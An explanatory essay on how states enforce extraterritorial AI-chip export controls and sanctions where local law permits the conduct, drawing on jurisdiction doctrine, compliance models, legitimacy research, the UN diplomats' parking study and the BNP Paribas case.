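# Enforcing AI rules where local law does not treat the conduct as wrong

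## Foreign rules that local law does not share

States regulate artificial intelligence partly through extraterritorial rules, which apply to conduct, people or goods outside their territory. The United States restricts who may receive advanced AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models, and the restriction still applies after the chips have left the country. The European Union applies its data and AI laws to companies on other continents. Many of the people bound by such rules live under local law that permits what the rules forbid, and some live under local law that rewards it. A trader abroad can commit a serious crime under American law without giving the local police any reason to investigate.

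### Making a rule, judging under it, enforcing it

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction, meaning its legal authority, into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for particular people and conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of the state's courts to try a case. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience or punish disobedience, by arrest, search, seizure or the collection of a fine. Each power has its own chapter in the current Restatement on foreign relations, a summary of US law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers.

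The classic authority on how far each power reaches is *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* (1927), decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court. In 1926 the French steamer Lotus struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. When the Lotus docked at Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France protested that Turkey had no authority to try a Frenchman for what he had done aboard a French ship, and the two governments took the dispute to the international court. It held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it, but that this does not prevent a state from trying a case at home about acts committed abroad. The court ruled for Turkey on its president's casting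 vote.

Turkey could try Demons because he was in a Turkish port. If the Lotus had sailed straight on to Marseille, Turkish police could not have gone there to arrest him. Enforcement normally stops at the border because arrest is a use of force, and each state reserves the lawful use of force within its territory to itself. Foreign officers who seize a suspect without local permission are kidnappers under local law. Courts also seldom enforce another country's criminal, tax or regulatory rules. So a state whose suspect stays abroad can wait for the suspect to travel, seize any money or property within its reach, or ask the other state for help. Extradition usually requires dual criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime in both states.

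### Grounds for reaching abroad, and the objections to them

A state needs some ground for making rules about conduct elsewhere. Section 402 of the American Law Institute's older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* lists the usual ones: conduct within the state's territory, conduct outside it that has substantial effects inside, the activities of the state's own nationals anywhere, and certain acts by foreigners against the state's security. In the Lotus case, *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* argued that the independence of states logically prevents any state's criminal law from having binding effect outside its territory, which would rule out most of these grounds. Few governments would go so far now, since nearly all punish some acts committed abroad, such as counterfeiting their currency. But milder versions of the objection persist, and they differ depending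 on the ground.

A state may regulate its citizens and companies wherever they go because they hold its nationality and can call on its protection. But the host country also has authority over everyone on its soil. An American company's subsidiary in Shanghai is a Chinese company under Chinese law, and most of its staff are probably Chinese. A US government order to the parent company changes what happens in China's economy, though nobody in China had a say in the order.

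The effects ground lets a state regulate conduct abroad that has, or is intended to have, a substantial effect inside its territory. The simplest case is a gunman who fires across a border. An AI chip that ends up in a foreign military laboratory is a much less direct case, because the harm the United States fears is a future loss of military advantage. Critics object that the effects ground has no clear limit. A subsidy or a software release in one country has substantial effects in dozens of others, and if all of them could regulate it, the rules of the largest market would tend to prevail. Section 403 of the same Restatement partly addresses this objection by barring a state from regulating where doing so would be unreasonable, but that state's own courts usually decide what is reasonable.

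Section 402 does not list the origin of technology, but chip controls depend on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, US jurisdiction covers "all U.S. origin items wherever located", foreign-made goods with enough controlled American content, and certain goods that foreign factories make using American technology or software. The threshold for American content is usually a percentage of the item's value. A foreign-made machine worth $100,000 that contains $20,000 of controlled American parts falls outside the regulations when shipped to most countries, where the threshold is 25 percent, but inside them when shipped to Iran, where it is 10 percent. For some sensitive goods, any amount of controlled American content brings them under the regulations.

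Defenders of the origin ground can argue that the United States could have refused to let the goods leave, so it may let them leave on conditions, and that a buyer who dislikes the conditions can shop elsewhere. But a sale transfers ownership, and later owners never agreed to the conditions. A US rule has applied to such owners since 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule can require a licence when a data centre anywhere begins to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if the present holder of the chips took no part in the original purchase. Another problem is that any of the world's roughly 200 countries could issue its own export rules, as Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, pointed out in the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Oral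 Reply to Supplementary Question* (2025). A server with parts from a dozen countries could then be subject to conditions from each.

A re-export control restricts the onward transfer of goods or technology after they leave the exporting state. The definition in BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* covers shipments from one foreign country to another and some disclosures within a single foreign country. Under US law, for example, an engineer in Singapore who shows controlled source code to a Brazilian colleague in the same office has re-exported it to Brazil. Whether a re-export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

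Sanctions draw on the same grounds. Primary sanctions forbid a state's own people and companies, and anyone acting on its territory, from dealing with a target. With secondary sanctions, a state threatens to penalize foreigners for dealing with a target it has sanctioned, even outside the state's territory. An American company that sells pumps to Iran breaches a primary sanction. A Chinese refinery may buy Iranian oil without involving any Americans, but the United States can still cut the refinery off from American customers and banks. Defenders say that this only withholds access to the American market, which the United States has the right to do, though the distinction may matter little to a refinery that needs dollars.

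### Four positions that local law can take

Local law may forbid the same act. Malaysia partly did this in July 2025, when its trade ministry, MITI, announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that such shipments now needed a Malaysian permit. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* traces the directive to a catch-all power over goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Under that power, a trader who knows or has reason to suspect misuse must notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead. American law, by contrast, depends largely on the product, the destination and the customer, so a shipment could in principle breach one country's rule and not the other's.

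Local law may also not cover the conduct at all. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act implements export controls agreed on by groups of states, which do not include the American chip controls. In *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry told parliament that the country had no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral controls. Related conduct can still be an offence. The ministry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* mentions false documents, incorrect declarations, and missing permits for goods on Singapore's own control list.

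A government may also encourage conduct that a foreign rule forbids. Suppose a city wants data centres and refunds part of the price of any new AI server, whatever its source. A local company that buys a restricted server breaches the foreign rule and receives a subsidy for the same purchase. Local prosecutors have no offence to charge, and other officials would prefer the trade to continue.

Local law may even punish people for obeying the foreign rule. Blocking statutes forbid people to comply with specified foreign rules, or let those harmed by such compliance sue. On 2 May 2026 China's commerce ministry forbade compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries that had allegedly traded with Iran. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order also binds foreign nationals in China and the Chinese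 subsidiaries of foreign companies, so it conflicts directly with any American rule that relies on nationality. A year earlier, after US guidance sought to restrict the use of Huawei's Ascend AI chips worldwide, the ministry warned that anyone who helped carry out the restrictions risked liability under Chinese law (Wang, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*, 2025).

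Neither Chinese measure concerned the purchase of American chips. A country can take different positions on different rules from the same foreign government, so it is more useful to ask about its position on a particular act.

### Wrong in local law, and rightful in local eyes

Local wrongfulness and local legitimacy can each exist without the other. Local wrongfulness is whether the law of the place where an act occurs treats that act as an offence or a civil wrong. Local legitimacy is whether the people subject to a rule believe it rightfully binds them, regardless of local law.

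Singapore's government comes close to treating the American controls as legitimate, though it does not make breaching them an offence. The Ministry of Home Affairs stated in *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026) that it investigates only breaches of Singapore's own laws, but that companies in Singapore should take foreign export controls into account and that it does not condone their using the country to get round them. This position is partly self-interested. In 2025 Balakrishnan told parliament that Singapore needs advanced chips itself and therefore has to watch the rules of the countries that make them. A minister's view is also poor evidence of what traders believe. A pure case of legitimacy would be a sales manager who turns down a lawful order because she thinks the foreign government is right to want those chips kept out of weapons programmes.

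Conduct can also be illegal without being widely seen as wrong. During Prohibition in the United States, selling alcohol was a crime from 1920 to 1933, but a great many Americans saw nothing wrong with buying it. Malaysia's chip permit could turn out the same way. *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, says the country adopted the permit under American pressure. MITI's announcement advised companies to respect the international obligations that apply to them to avoid secondary sanctions. A trader who applies for the permit only to avoid sanctions obeys Malaysian law without accepting that anyone had a right to demand it. Evidence of smuggling would not settle whether Malaysian traders in general reject the demand, because people who break a rule may still agree with it, as most thieves would agree that theft is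 wrong.

### One server, three countries

In a hypothetical case, a dealer in California sells a server full of restricted AI chips to a trading company in a transit state, a country through which controlled goods pass on the way to the final buyer. The trading company ships it on to a cloud business in China. All three know the destination from the start, and none of them applies for a US licence. US law formally covers all three, but the chance of an arrest falls with each border the server crosses.

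The dealer breaks US law and lives within reach of US police. For many transit states, the first leg of the shipment generally needs a licence on its own. The rule of November 2026 restored that requirement for three groups of countries listed in US regulations, one of which is the countries under a US arms embargo. Citing the risk of diversion, it added Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception in those five for recipients that have American headquarters. If the transit state is on none of these lists, the dealer's liability depends on what the dealer knew, because the regulations forbid selling an item while knowing that a violation will follow. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) describes a similar case, the arrest of Greg Lui, whom US prosecutors accuse of using a technology company to send servers to China without licences. If the trading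 company had lied to the dealer about the destination, the dealer might have committed no crime, and the main offender would be abroad.

When the trading company sends the server to China, it breaks US law on re-exports, even if its director has never been to the United States. US agents cannot arrest the director at the company's office, but local police can if the shipment is also an offence under local law. It probably is in a country with a permit rule like Malaysia's, where customs officers can also seize the server. On 15 October 2026, officers at Malaysia's main airport intercepted 30 servers that the shipper had declared as electric components.

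Where local law does not prohibit the conduct itself, whether the trading company can be prosecuted there depends on how it got the server. In Singapore, executives of a group of companies called Aperia allegedly told the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). The charges are fraud by false representation, which does not depend on American export law, and money laundering. By mid-November a fifth person faced 41 charges over 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). The director in our example told the dealer the truth, so a fraud charge of this kind would have no basis. That director could live openly in the transit state and would mainly have to worry about travelling to the United States or to a third country willing to arrest and extradite.

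If the server cleared Chinese customs honestly and no Chinese law forbids the purchase, Chinese police have no ground to arrest the buyer. American prosecutors can charge the buyer with conspiracy, since the buyer knew of the plan, but the charge will remain pending in a California court until the buyer goes somewhere that will hand them over. If the buyer later resells the server to a company across the street, US law treats the sale as an in-country transfer, which can require its own licence, even though both parties, the money and the server are all in China by then.

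### What a government's signature does not settle

A treaty would remove one difficulty for the states that sign it, because the sovereignty objections above are to rules that a state never agreed to. Balakrishnan made the same distinction in saying that Singapore enforces export controls that states have negotiated together but not those that one state announces alone.

But the treaty binds the state, and in many countries it creates no duties for a chip trader or a laboratory until parliament passes implementing legislation. Once that law is in force, the forbidden act is a local offence, and local police can make the arrest that foreign police could not. The trader may still see the new statute as a foreign demand, because nobody consulted the trader before the government signed the treaty and the forbidden sales may have been most of the business.

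## Why people obey, or ignore, a rule their community does not share

Whether a trader accepts a foreign rule is only one of several things that decide whether the trader obeys it. A simple model keeps them apart. A person complies when

G < pF + M + S

G is the gain from violating the rule and p is the chance of detection. F is the reachable penalty, the part of the legal penalty that the enforcing state can impose on this person. M is the moral burden of doing something one believes is wrong. S is the loss of local standing, as when customers leave and colleagues stop returning calls. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* (1999) similarly attributes compliance with social norms to internalised values, disapproval, refusals to deal with the offender, and sometimes private violence.

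The model is useful here because it shows how several deterrents can weaken at once when a rule is foreign, although it values conscience crudely and few people do this sum before they act. In an invented example, a dealer can make $200,000 by diverting a server to a forbidden buyer. In the country that made the rule, the dealer faces a 20 percent chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, an expected cost of $200,000. Conscience and reputation add $30,000 each, so the dealer obeys. In another country, the law permits the sale and people see nothing wrong with it. The foreign government detects only 4 percent of such sales there and can reach only the $250,000 the dealer keeps in an overseas bank account. The expected cost falls to $10,000, one-twentieth of what the dealer makes from the sale. Tripling the penalty to $3 million would not change that cost, because the government could still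 reach only $250,000.

Local law and local opinion affect different terms. When an act is not locally wrongful, p falls because local police are not looking for it. F falls because no local court will punish it and because the dual criminality requirement often blocks extradition. M and S depend more on whether local people see the rule as legitimate, so they can survive where local law does not prohibit the act. Where people reject the rule, M may be close to zero, and S can even change sign, since someone who gets scarce goods past an unpopular embargo may be admired for it. G often rises because a ban makes the goods scarcer and buyers pay more.

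### Insiders and the chance of detection

Local opinion also affects p, because authorities often learn of a violation from people close to it. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) cites 2014 figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners on how frauds first came to light. Tips accounted for 42.2 percent, management reviews for 16.0 percent and law enforcement agencies for only 2.2 percent. These figures probably overstate how much tips help against smuggling, because they concern occupational fraud, where the employer is usually the victim and wants to hear about it. A company that profits from a forbidden export has no reason to set up a hotline for tips.

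Suppose that n people know of a violation and that each reports it with probability w. The chance that at least one of them reports is

1 − (1 − w)^n

The term (1 − w) is the chance that one person stays silent, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that everybody does. If 20 people know, the chance of a report is about 33 percent when w is 2 percent and about 4 percent when w is 0.2 percent. These values of w are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much less willing people are to report a breach of a rule they reject. At the lower value, about 200 people would have to know for the chance to reach 33 percent, and smugglers can usually keep the number below that.

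The formula assumes that the 20 people decide independently, and they often won't. If they all follow the same boss, so that either everyone would report or no one would, the chance of a report is w, or 2 percent. The formula also assumes that w is the same for everyone. If w is 0.2 percent for 19 people but 30 percent for one, perhaps a recent hire from abroad who thinks the rule is right, the chance of a report is again about 33 percent. So insider reporting may work without wide acceptance of the rule, as long as someone inside accepts it or has a grudge. This would matter for an international AI agreement that relied on insider reporting.

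An insider's report also has to reach an authority that can act on it. If the conduct is not an offence under local law, the local police will drop the case. The insider then has to report it to a foreign government, which colleagues in some places would call betrayal.

### How lawbreaking protects itself

The formula takes w as given. Acemoglu and Jackson's model explains why w might collapse. Each person in the model has a preferred level of some harmful behaviour, such as the share of sales a business hides from the tax office. Everyone commits to a level and then meets a partner at random. People lose out by departing from their own preference, by differing from their partner, and through the harm that others' behaviour does to them. Differing from a partner is a disadvantage because it is awkward for one business to declare a sale that the other wants to hide. The law sets a cap on the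 behaviour. Officials observe each pair only some of the time, and otherwise detection depends on the partner. A lawbreaker who is found out pays a fine and has to reduce the behaviour to the cap.

People who keep within the cap report partners who exceed it. In the basic version of the model, they lose nothing by reporting, and it brings the partner's behaviour closer to their own and reduces the harm they suffer. Lawbreakers keep quiet because an investigation of the partner would also reveal their own lawbreaking. Leaving official inspections aside, a lawbreaker's chance of being reported is therefore the chance of meeting someone who obeys, which equals the share of the population that obeys. The same law and fine can lead to near-universal obedience in one society and widespread lawbreaking in another, simply because of what people expect of each other. Only a very large fine rules out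 widespread lawbreaking, and a foreign government may have no way to collect one.

This is also why a stricter law can increase lawbreaking. Lowering the cap makes the law harder to obey, so some people who used to obey it stop, and they also stop reporting others. Breaking the law then becomes safer, so more people do it. Total harm can rise or fall, because those who still obey now do less of the harmful thing. But if a partner's behaviour hurts people badly enough, a stricter law can increase obedience, because people want to remain able to report.

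Acemoglu and Jackson compare sudden and gradual tightening of a law in a model where each generation interacts with the one before it. Suppose that businesses hide about 50 percent of their sales and a new law suddenly caps the hidden share at 10 percent. The older businesses obeyed the law of their time, so they could safely report a younger partner. But a report would force the partner down to 10 percent and leave the two businesses 40 points apart, so the older ones say nothing. The younger ones foresee this, and at first all of them ignore the law. Some of the next generation obey, but much lawbreaking persists. If the cap instead falls to 48 percent, then 46, and so on, each change is so small that even a slight risk of an official fine makes it worth obeying. Each generation gets used to the new level, and society can reach the 10 percent cap with everyone complying.

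The result holds only when people care much more about matching their partners than about their own preferences, and when official enforcement is rare but not absent. Foreign rules may not meet the second condition. If no local official ever inspects or fines anyone, people have little reason to take even the first small step towards compliance, so a foreign government gains little by tightening slowly. Abrupt laws have also sometimes worked. Acemoglu and Jackson's own example is civil rights legislation, which changed behaviour and attitudes in the American South within a generation despite sharp conflict with local norms. However, the federal government had courts and officers there to enforce it.

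A "norm" in this model is the pattern of behaviour that people expect from each other. This differs from legitimacy as defined earlier, because people could all privately think the law fair and still break it because they expect others to. Acemoglu and Jackson suggest that the model could be adapted to people who report out of moral conviction, but they do not develop that version.

In one of their extensions, lawbreakers can seek each other out instead of meeting at random, which weakens enforcement because fewer of them deal with anyone who might report them. They expect this to be more of a problem with smuggling than with tax evasion, and chip brokers who choose their own buyers fit the description well. In another extension, people live under two laws, and breaking either one makes it risky to report breaches of the other. A very strict law that most people break can then undermine a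 law they would otherwise have upheld. For instance, a freight agent who routinely breaches a foreign export rule might keep quiet about a colleague's forged customs papers, even though forgery is a crime everywhere.

The third extension adds a downside to reporting, and the law then goes unenforced against minor breaches even though it still forbids them. Rewards can offset this downside. The US tax authority pays informants up to 30 percent of what it recovers, and one former UBS banker received $104 million. A foreign government can offer such sums to people it could never arrest. Money may not remove the stigma, though. Jackson told Stanford News (2014) that it is very hard to remove because whistleblowing often means reporting on one's own community.

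### Do people obey when they have little to fear?

All this assumes that norms and beliefs affect behaviour. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the social psychologist Tom Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). According to Hamilton's *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991), the study began in 1984 with telephone interviews of 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents, 804 of whom were interviewed again a year later. They said how often they broke everyday laws, such as speed limits, and what they thought of those laws and of the authorities behind them. Compliance correlated mainly with believing that the act was wrong in itself and that the authorities were entitled to obedience, and less with fear of punishment.

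Tyler then asked where the sense of entitlement came from, using the respondents who had had serious dealings with the police or the courts, 652 in the first round and 291 in the second. Fair procedure mattered more to them than a favourable result, and a large part of it was the chance to have their say. If that is right, extraterritorial rules start at a disadvantage, because a broker in a transit state has no vote in the country that wrote the rule and will probably never get to put a case to one of its officials.

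But Tyler's figures may not show cause and effect. Hamilton, who admired the book, warned that causal models of this kind are "theories, not facts", because several models can fit the same answers. People may judge a court's procedures fair because they already respect the court, which is the reverse of the effect Tyler proposed. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* reviews an early dispute about this, over obedience to unpopular Supreme Court rulings, and finds that neither side could settle it. Later evidence has not settled it either. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* accepts that three decades of research have linked perceived fairness to legitimacy, but finds little evidence that deliberate efforts to police more fairly make the public much more cooperative. Nagin and Telep, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reached a similar view in 2017 and kept to it after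 reviewing newer studies. *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* examined the order in which young offenders' opinions changed, and left it unclear whether fair treatment raises legitimacy at all.

Hamilton also doubted whether the findings would hold outside stable, prosperous democracies. Tyler's respondents were judging their own country's authorities, so the study makes it plausible that M is large for many people under their own law but does not estimate M under someone else's law.

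Parking rules offer a closer test because parts of the American public feel no moral duty to keep them, according to *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler's short account of his findings. For years, United Nations diplomats in New York could also break these rules without paying, because they had immunity. The city could ticket their cars but could not make them pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million.

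Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared unpaid parking tickets among UN diplomats from 149 countries in New York. The diplomats had the same immunity, and nearly all their missions were within a mile of the UN, so differences in behaviour probably reflected norms they had brought from home. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year and Egypt's 141, while Norway's, Sweden's and Canada's had none. Countries that scored worse on a standard corruption index tended to have more of them, and a gap in scores like that between Nigeria and Norway was associated with a difference of about 80 percent in unpaid tickets. The pattern was loose, however, and Colombia's diplomats had no unpaid tickets despite their country's poor score.

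In autumn 2002 the US State Department let the city remove the diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid tickets, which gave the city a penalty it could impose without arresting anyone. The city punished 30 countries as a warning to the rest. Unpaid violations fell by more than 98 percent, and Kuwait's average fell from 249 a year to less than one. Penalties were by far the stronger influence in this case, although diplomats from more corrupt countries still had more tickets than others.

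New York's 98 percent fall is a poor guide to how penalties would affect chip smuggling. Violations there were easy to detect, because an illegally parked car stands in the street with its number plate showing. Raising the penalty, F, therefore raised the expected penalty, pF. A server in a private data centre is much harder to find, and diverting it brings a far greater gain than a convenient parking space does.

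The finding about norms is less secure than the finding about enforcement. Diplomats from some countries may have paid their tickets because they feared trouble at home, not because they thought it wrong to leave them unpaid. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets for stories about diplomats' parking in New York and found only 25. They also found no sign that early offenders had shorter postings, but they concede that neither check is conclusive. The corruption index is also an indirect measure, because it reflects how readily officials at home abuse their position. A diplomat could have strict standards about that and still think New York's parking rules absurd. Somewhat closer evidence about legitimacy is that diplomats from countries that received American economic aid had roughly half as many unpaid tickets, other things being equal. Fisman and Miguel suggest goodwill as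 the reason, but diplomats may also have been wary of annoying a donor.

Good habits also seem to have weakened over time. Unpaid tickets increased with a diplomat's time in New York, and the proportional increase was steepest among those from the least corrupt countries, who had started with very few. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant when the analysis compared only changes within each diplomat's own record. A scrupulous trader who moves to a town where everyone ignores a foreign rule may likewise begin to ignore it.

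### Laws copied from abroad

Illegal parking was an offence in New York whether or not the diplomats paid. A foreign rule can gain the same formal status if a local parliament enacts it. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) examined what happened when countries imported whole legal systems from Europe, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Of the 49 countries in their sample, ten had developed their own formal law and 39 had received it from elsewhere. They called a transplant receptive if the country had adapted the law to local conditions or if its people already knew the basic principles. Eleven of the 39 were receptive transplants and 28 were unreceptive.

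Japan was receptive because its reformers studied French and German models for years and left room for local custom in the final codes. Colombia adopted Spain's 1829 commercial code almost unchanged, and it seems to have made its few alterations without much idea of how they would affect business. Australia counts as receptive because the settlers brought English law with them and already understood it, though the people they dispossessed had no say.

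Berkowitz and colleagues then compared how well legal institutions worked between 1980 and 1995, using an index that combined ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the security of contracts and property. Unreceptive transplants scored 0.7 standard deviations lower, and 0.87 lower on a second set of ratings from 1997–98. Receptive transplants did about as well as countries that had written their own law. Which European system a country had copied mattered less. They argue that people will not take disputes to court under a law, or press for honest judges, unless they understand the law and find it useful, and that without this demand the law has little effect in practice.

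The finding covers entire legal systems over a century or more, so it is only suggestive for a single export rule. Much also depends on how the researchers classified each country. The legal scholar Bakardjieva Engelbrekt questions whether legal systems can be sorted so neatly into families, and stresses the gap between law in books and law in action. Berkowitz and colleagues reclassified several disputed countries, and their main result held. A harder problem is that by the start of 1994 only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compared with 18 of the other 21 countries. The analysis adjusts for membership, but with so little overlap it cannot cleanly separate the effect of how a country received its law from the effects of other differences between rich and poor countries. Many unreceptive transplants were also colonies, and colonial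 rule could have damaged their courts in other ways.

Still, the study suggests that implementing legislation does not by itself make traders see the point of a law or make their employees more willing to report them.

### From individuals to companies

Most AI rules are addressed to companies, but much of this evidence is about individuals with small stakes, such as New York parking violations, where the typical fine was $55. Acemoglu and Jackson's model needs the least adjustment to fit companies because their main examples are business partners, but it treats each business as a single decision-maker.

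In a real company, the people who gain from a violation are often not the ones penalized for it. A sales director may earn a commission on a forbidden order while the shareholders pay the fine three years later. A company can also work around an employee's conscience. If one manager refuses to sign, the order may go to another who will, so the relevant M is that of the least scrupulous person with authority to approve the sale. Tyler's findings therefore probably apply poorly to a company's decision to violate a rule. They may apply better to whether the violation stays secret, because the manager who refused to sign still knows about it. A large company also needs more people than a small one to carry out a shipment, which raises n.

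The response to penalties probably carries over best, provided the company has something to lose. A multinational with $500 million of yearly sales in the United States should turn down a forbidden deal worth $2 million even if the chance of losing those sales is only 1 percent, since the expected loss is $5 million. A trading company set up last month with a rented office and one customer can take the deal and close down if anyone asks questions. This difference explains much of how companies respond to sanctions. It also means that a large company worries mostly about its standing with banks and suppliers abroad, who may take the foreign rule seriously when its neighbours do not.

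### Separating legitimacy from profit and reach

Rules that local people reject also tend to be profitable to break and hard to enforce, so when companies ignore a foreign rule on a large scale, it is hard to tell whether its lack of legitimacy is the reason. Suppose a Chinese company buys restricted American AI chips. The chips are scarce and valuable, American police cannot enter the country, and the Chinese government has criticised US chip controls. Any one of these might explain the purchase. If the chips are worth $10 million to the company and the expected penalty is $100,000, the company would buy them even if it were willing to give up $1 million to avoid breaking the rule, so we cannot tell from the purchase whether it had qualms. Legitimacy can only change decisions that are otherwise close, so researchers should look for its effect in deals with modest profits or real risks.

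A good comparison would vary legitimacy and hold the rest constant. Suppose traders in one port handle two kinds of electronic parts with similar profit margins. The same foreign government restricts both and punishes violations equally, and local law covers neither. One rule keeps parts from a militia the townspeople fear, and the other keeps parts from a neighbouring country they like. If the traders break the second rule much more often, legitimacy is the most likely reason. The diplomats study similarly compared people from many backgrounds in one city under one set of penalties, and researchers could repeat it with traders of different nationalities in a free port.

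Another chance to test this comes when a government has signed a treaty adopting a rule it used to reject but has not yet passed implementing legislation. Until it does, profits and penalties stay roughly the same, but the rule now has the government's endorsement. A drop in violations would suggest that endorsement affects compliance, although some traders might simply be leaving the trade before the new law takes effect. New York provided the reverse comparison in 2002, when the reach of enforcement changed but opinion did not.

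In all these comparisons, researchers would need to count violations without relying on reports. Suppose 100 violations occur in a town where people reject the rule, and insiders expose 4 percent of them, so four are recorded. In a town where people accept the rule, only 50 violations occur, but insiders expose 33 percent, so 16 or 17 are recorded. The more obedient town then looks about four times worse. Researchers could avoid this distortion by inspecting shipments at random, or by sending the same suspicious enquiry to many dealers and counting how many offer to sell.

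## Sanctions: obedience through banks and market access

Sanctions are the clearest case of a state getting foreigners to obey a rule they reject. The United States has no police in Istanbul or Jakarta, but most international banks there depend on American banks to move dollars. The US government can threaten to cut a bank off from that service, which is a large penalty that requires no arrests and no help from a local court.

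### A dollar payment between two foreign companies

Suppose an importer in Turkey buys $1 million of palm oil from an exporter in Indonesia, and they agree to settle in dollars because neither wants the other's currency. The importer tells its bank in Istanbul to pay, and the bank deducts $1 million from the importer's dollar account. The balance in that account is only the Istanbul bank's promise to pay. The bank keeps its own dollars at a bank in New York, in an account called a correspondent account.

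The Istanbul bank sends its New York correspondent an instruction, usually through SWIFT, a messaging network based in Belgium. The correspondent takes $1 million out of the Istanbul bank's account and passes it to a second New York bank, where the exporter's bank in Jakarta has an account. The two New York banks settle with each other through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or through CHIPS, a private clearing house. The Jakarta bank's balance in New York goes up by $1 million, and the bank credits the exporter, completing the process called dollar clearing.

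The US has jurisdiction because two American banks performed a service in New York. If the cargo was Iranian oil, that service violated US law, and the two banks can face civil penalties even if they did not know the oil's origin. US law also forbids causing such a violation, so the Istanbul bank can be liable for an instruction that its clerk typed in Turkey. Critics consider this connection to the US weak, since the goods, both companies and both companies' banks were outside the country. Defenders usually reply that the companies could have chosen another currency.

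Some dollar payments never reach New York. If both companies bank with the same Istanbul bank, it can settle the payment by changing two entries in its own books. Hong Kong also has a local clearing system for dollars. But banks that settle this way build up dollar balances with each other, and they generally have to settle those balances through New York.

*New Russia Sanctions Intensify Pressure on Banks Worldwide* (National Law Review, 2023) explains that the US Treasury can deny a foreign bank correspondent accounts and payable-through accounts, which let the bank's customers draw directly on an account in the United States. The Treasury may also freeze the bank's American property. Every customer who trades in dollars then has to find another bank, even though the great majority had nothing to do with the forbidden business. Other foreign banks may also drop the bank for fear of losing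 their own accounts.

### BNP Paribas

The French bank BNP Paribas received the largest penalty of this kind in 2014. AP reported at the time that the bank admitted moving money for clients in Sudan, Cuba and Iran through its New York office from at least 2004 to 2012. It agreed to forfeit more than $8.8 billion and pay a $140 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court* (2014). It was charged with conspiring to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most US sanctions, and the older Trading with the Enemy Act, which underlies the embargo on Cuba.

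Much of this business was lawful in France, because European restrictions on Sudan were narrower than the American ones and Europe had no embargo on Cuba. If BNP had settled the same trades in euros in Paris, the prosecutors would have had no New York transactions to build a case on. The bank knew that using dollars exposed it to American law. Its staff left Sudanese names out of payment messages and sent money through small banks in other countries so that the New York office would not see where it came from. In 2005 a compliance officer warned colleagues that this circumvented the US embargo, but the practice continued.

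The forfeiture was so large because the authorities set it equal to the value of the unlawful transactions, not what the bank had earned from them, according to IBTimes UK's *BNP Paribas Pays $9bn and Pleads Guilty to Violating US Sanctions*. If a bank earns $500 for clearing a $1 million payment, forfeiting the $1 million costs it 2,000 times its gain. Any chance of detection above 0.05 percent would then make the payment unprofitable on average. Regulators also barred BNP from certain dollar transactions for a year, which Firstpost, an Indian news site, called unprecedented.

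The amount depended on more than the payments themselves. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Tour de Fraud*, the deputy attorney general, James Cole, attributed it to prolonged misconduct and to the bank's failure to cooperate, which had made it harder to charge the individuals responsible. France's president, François Hollande, had complained to President Obama that the expected penalty was disproportionate. BNP still paid the total of about €6.7 billion, which exceeded its 2013 profit of about €4.8 billion. It owned a large retail bank in California and cleared dollars for customers around the world, so defying the American courts would probably have cost it more.

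The case shows how much the United States can extract from a foreign bank, but it is weaker evidence that the threat of penalties deters violations. The payments went on for at least eight years, presumably because people at the bank thought that they were unlikely to be caught or that the penalty would be modest.

### Parents, insurers and suppliers

A state can use parent companies, as well as banks, to put pressure on people it cannot reach. Since 2012, US law has made American parent companies liable if their foreign subsidiaries trade with Iran in ways that would be illegal for the parent. The manager of a subsidiary in Dubai may never visit the United States, but the parent company in Ohio can dismiss the manager, and has reason to because it would pay the fine.

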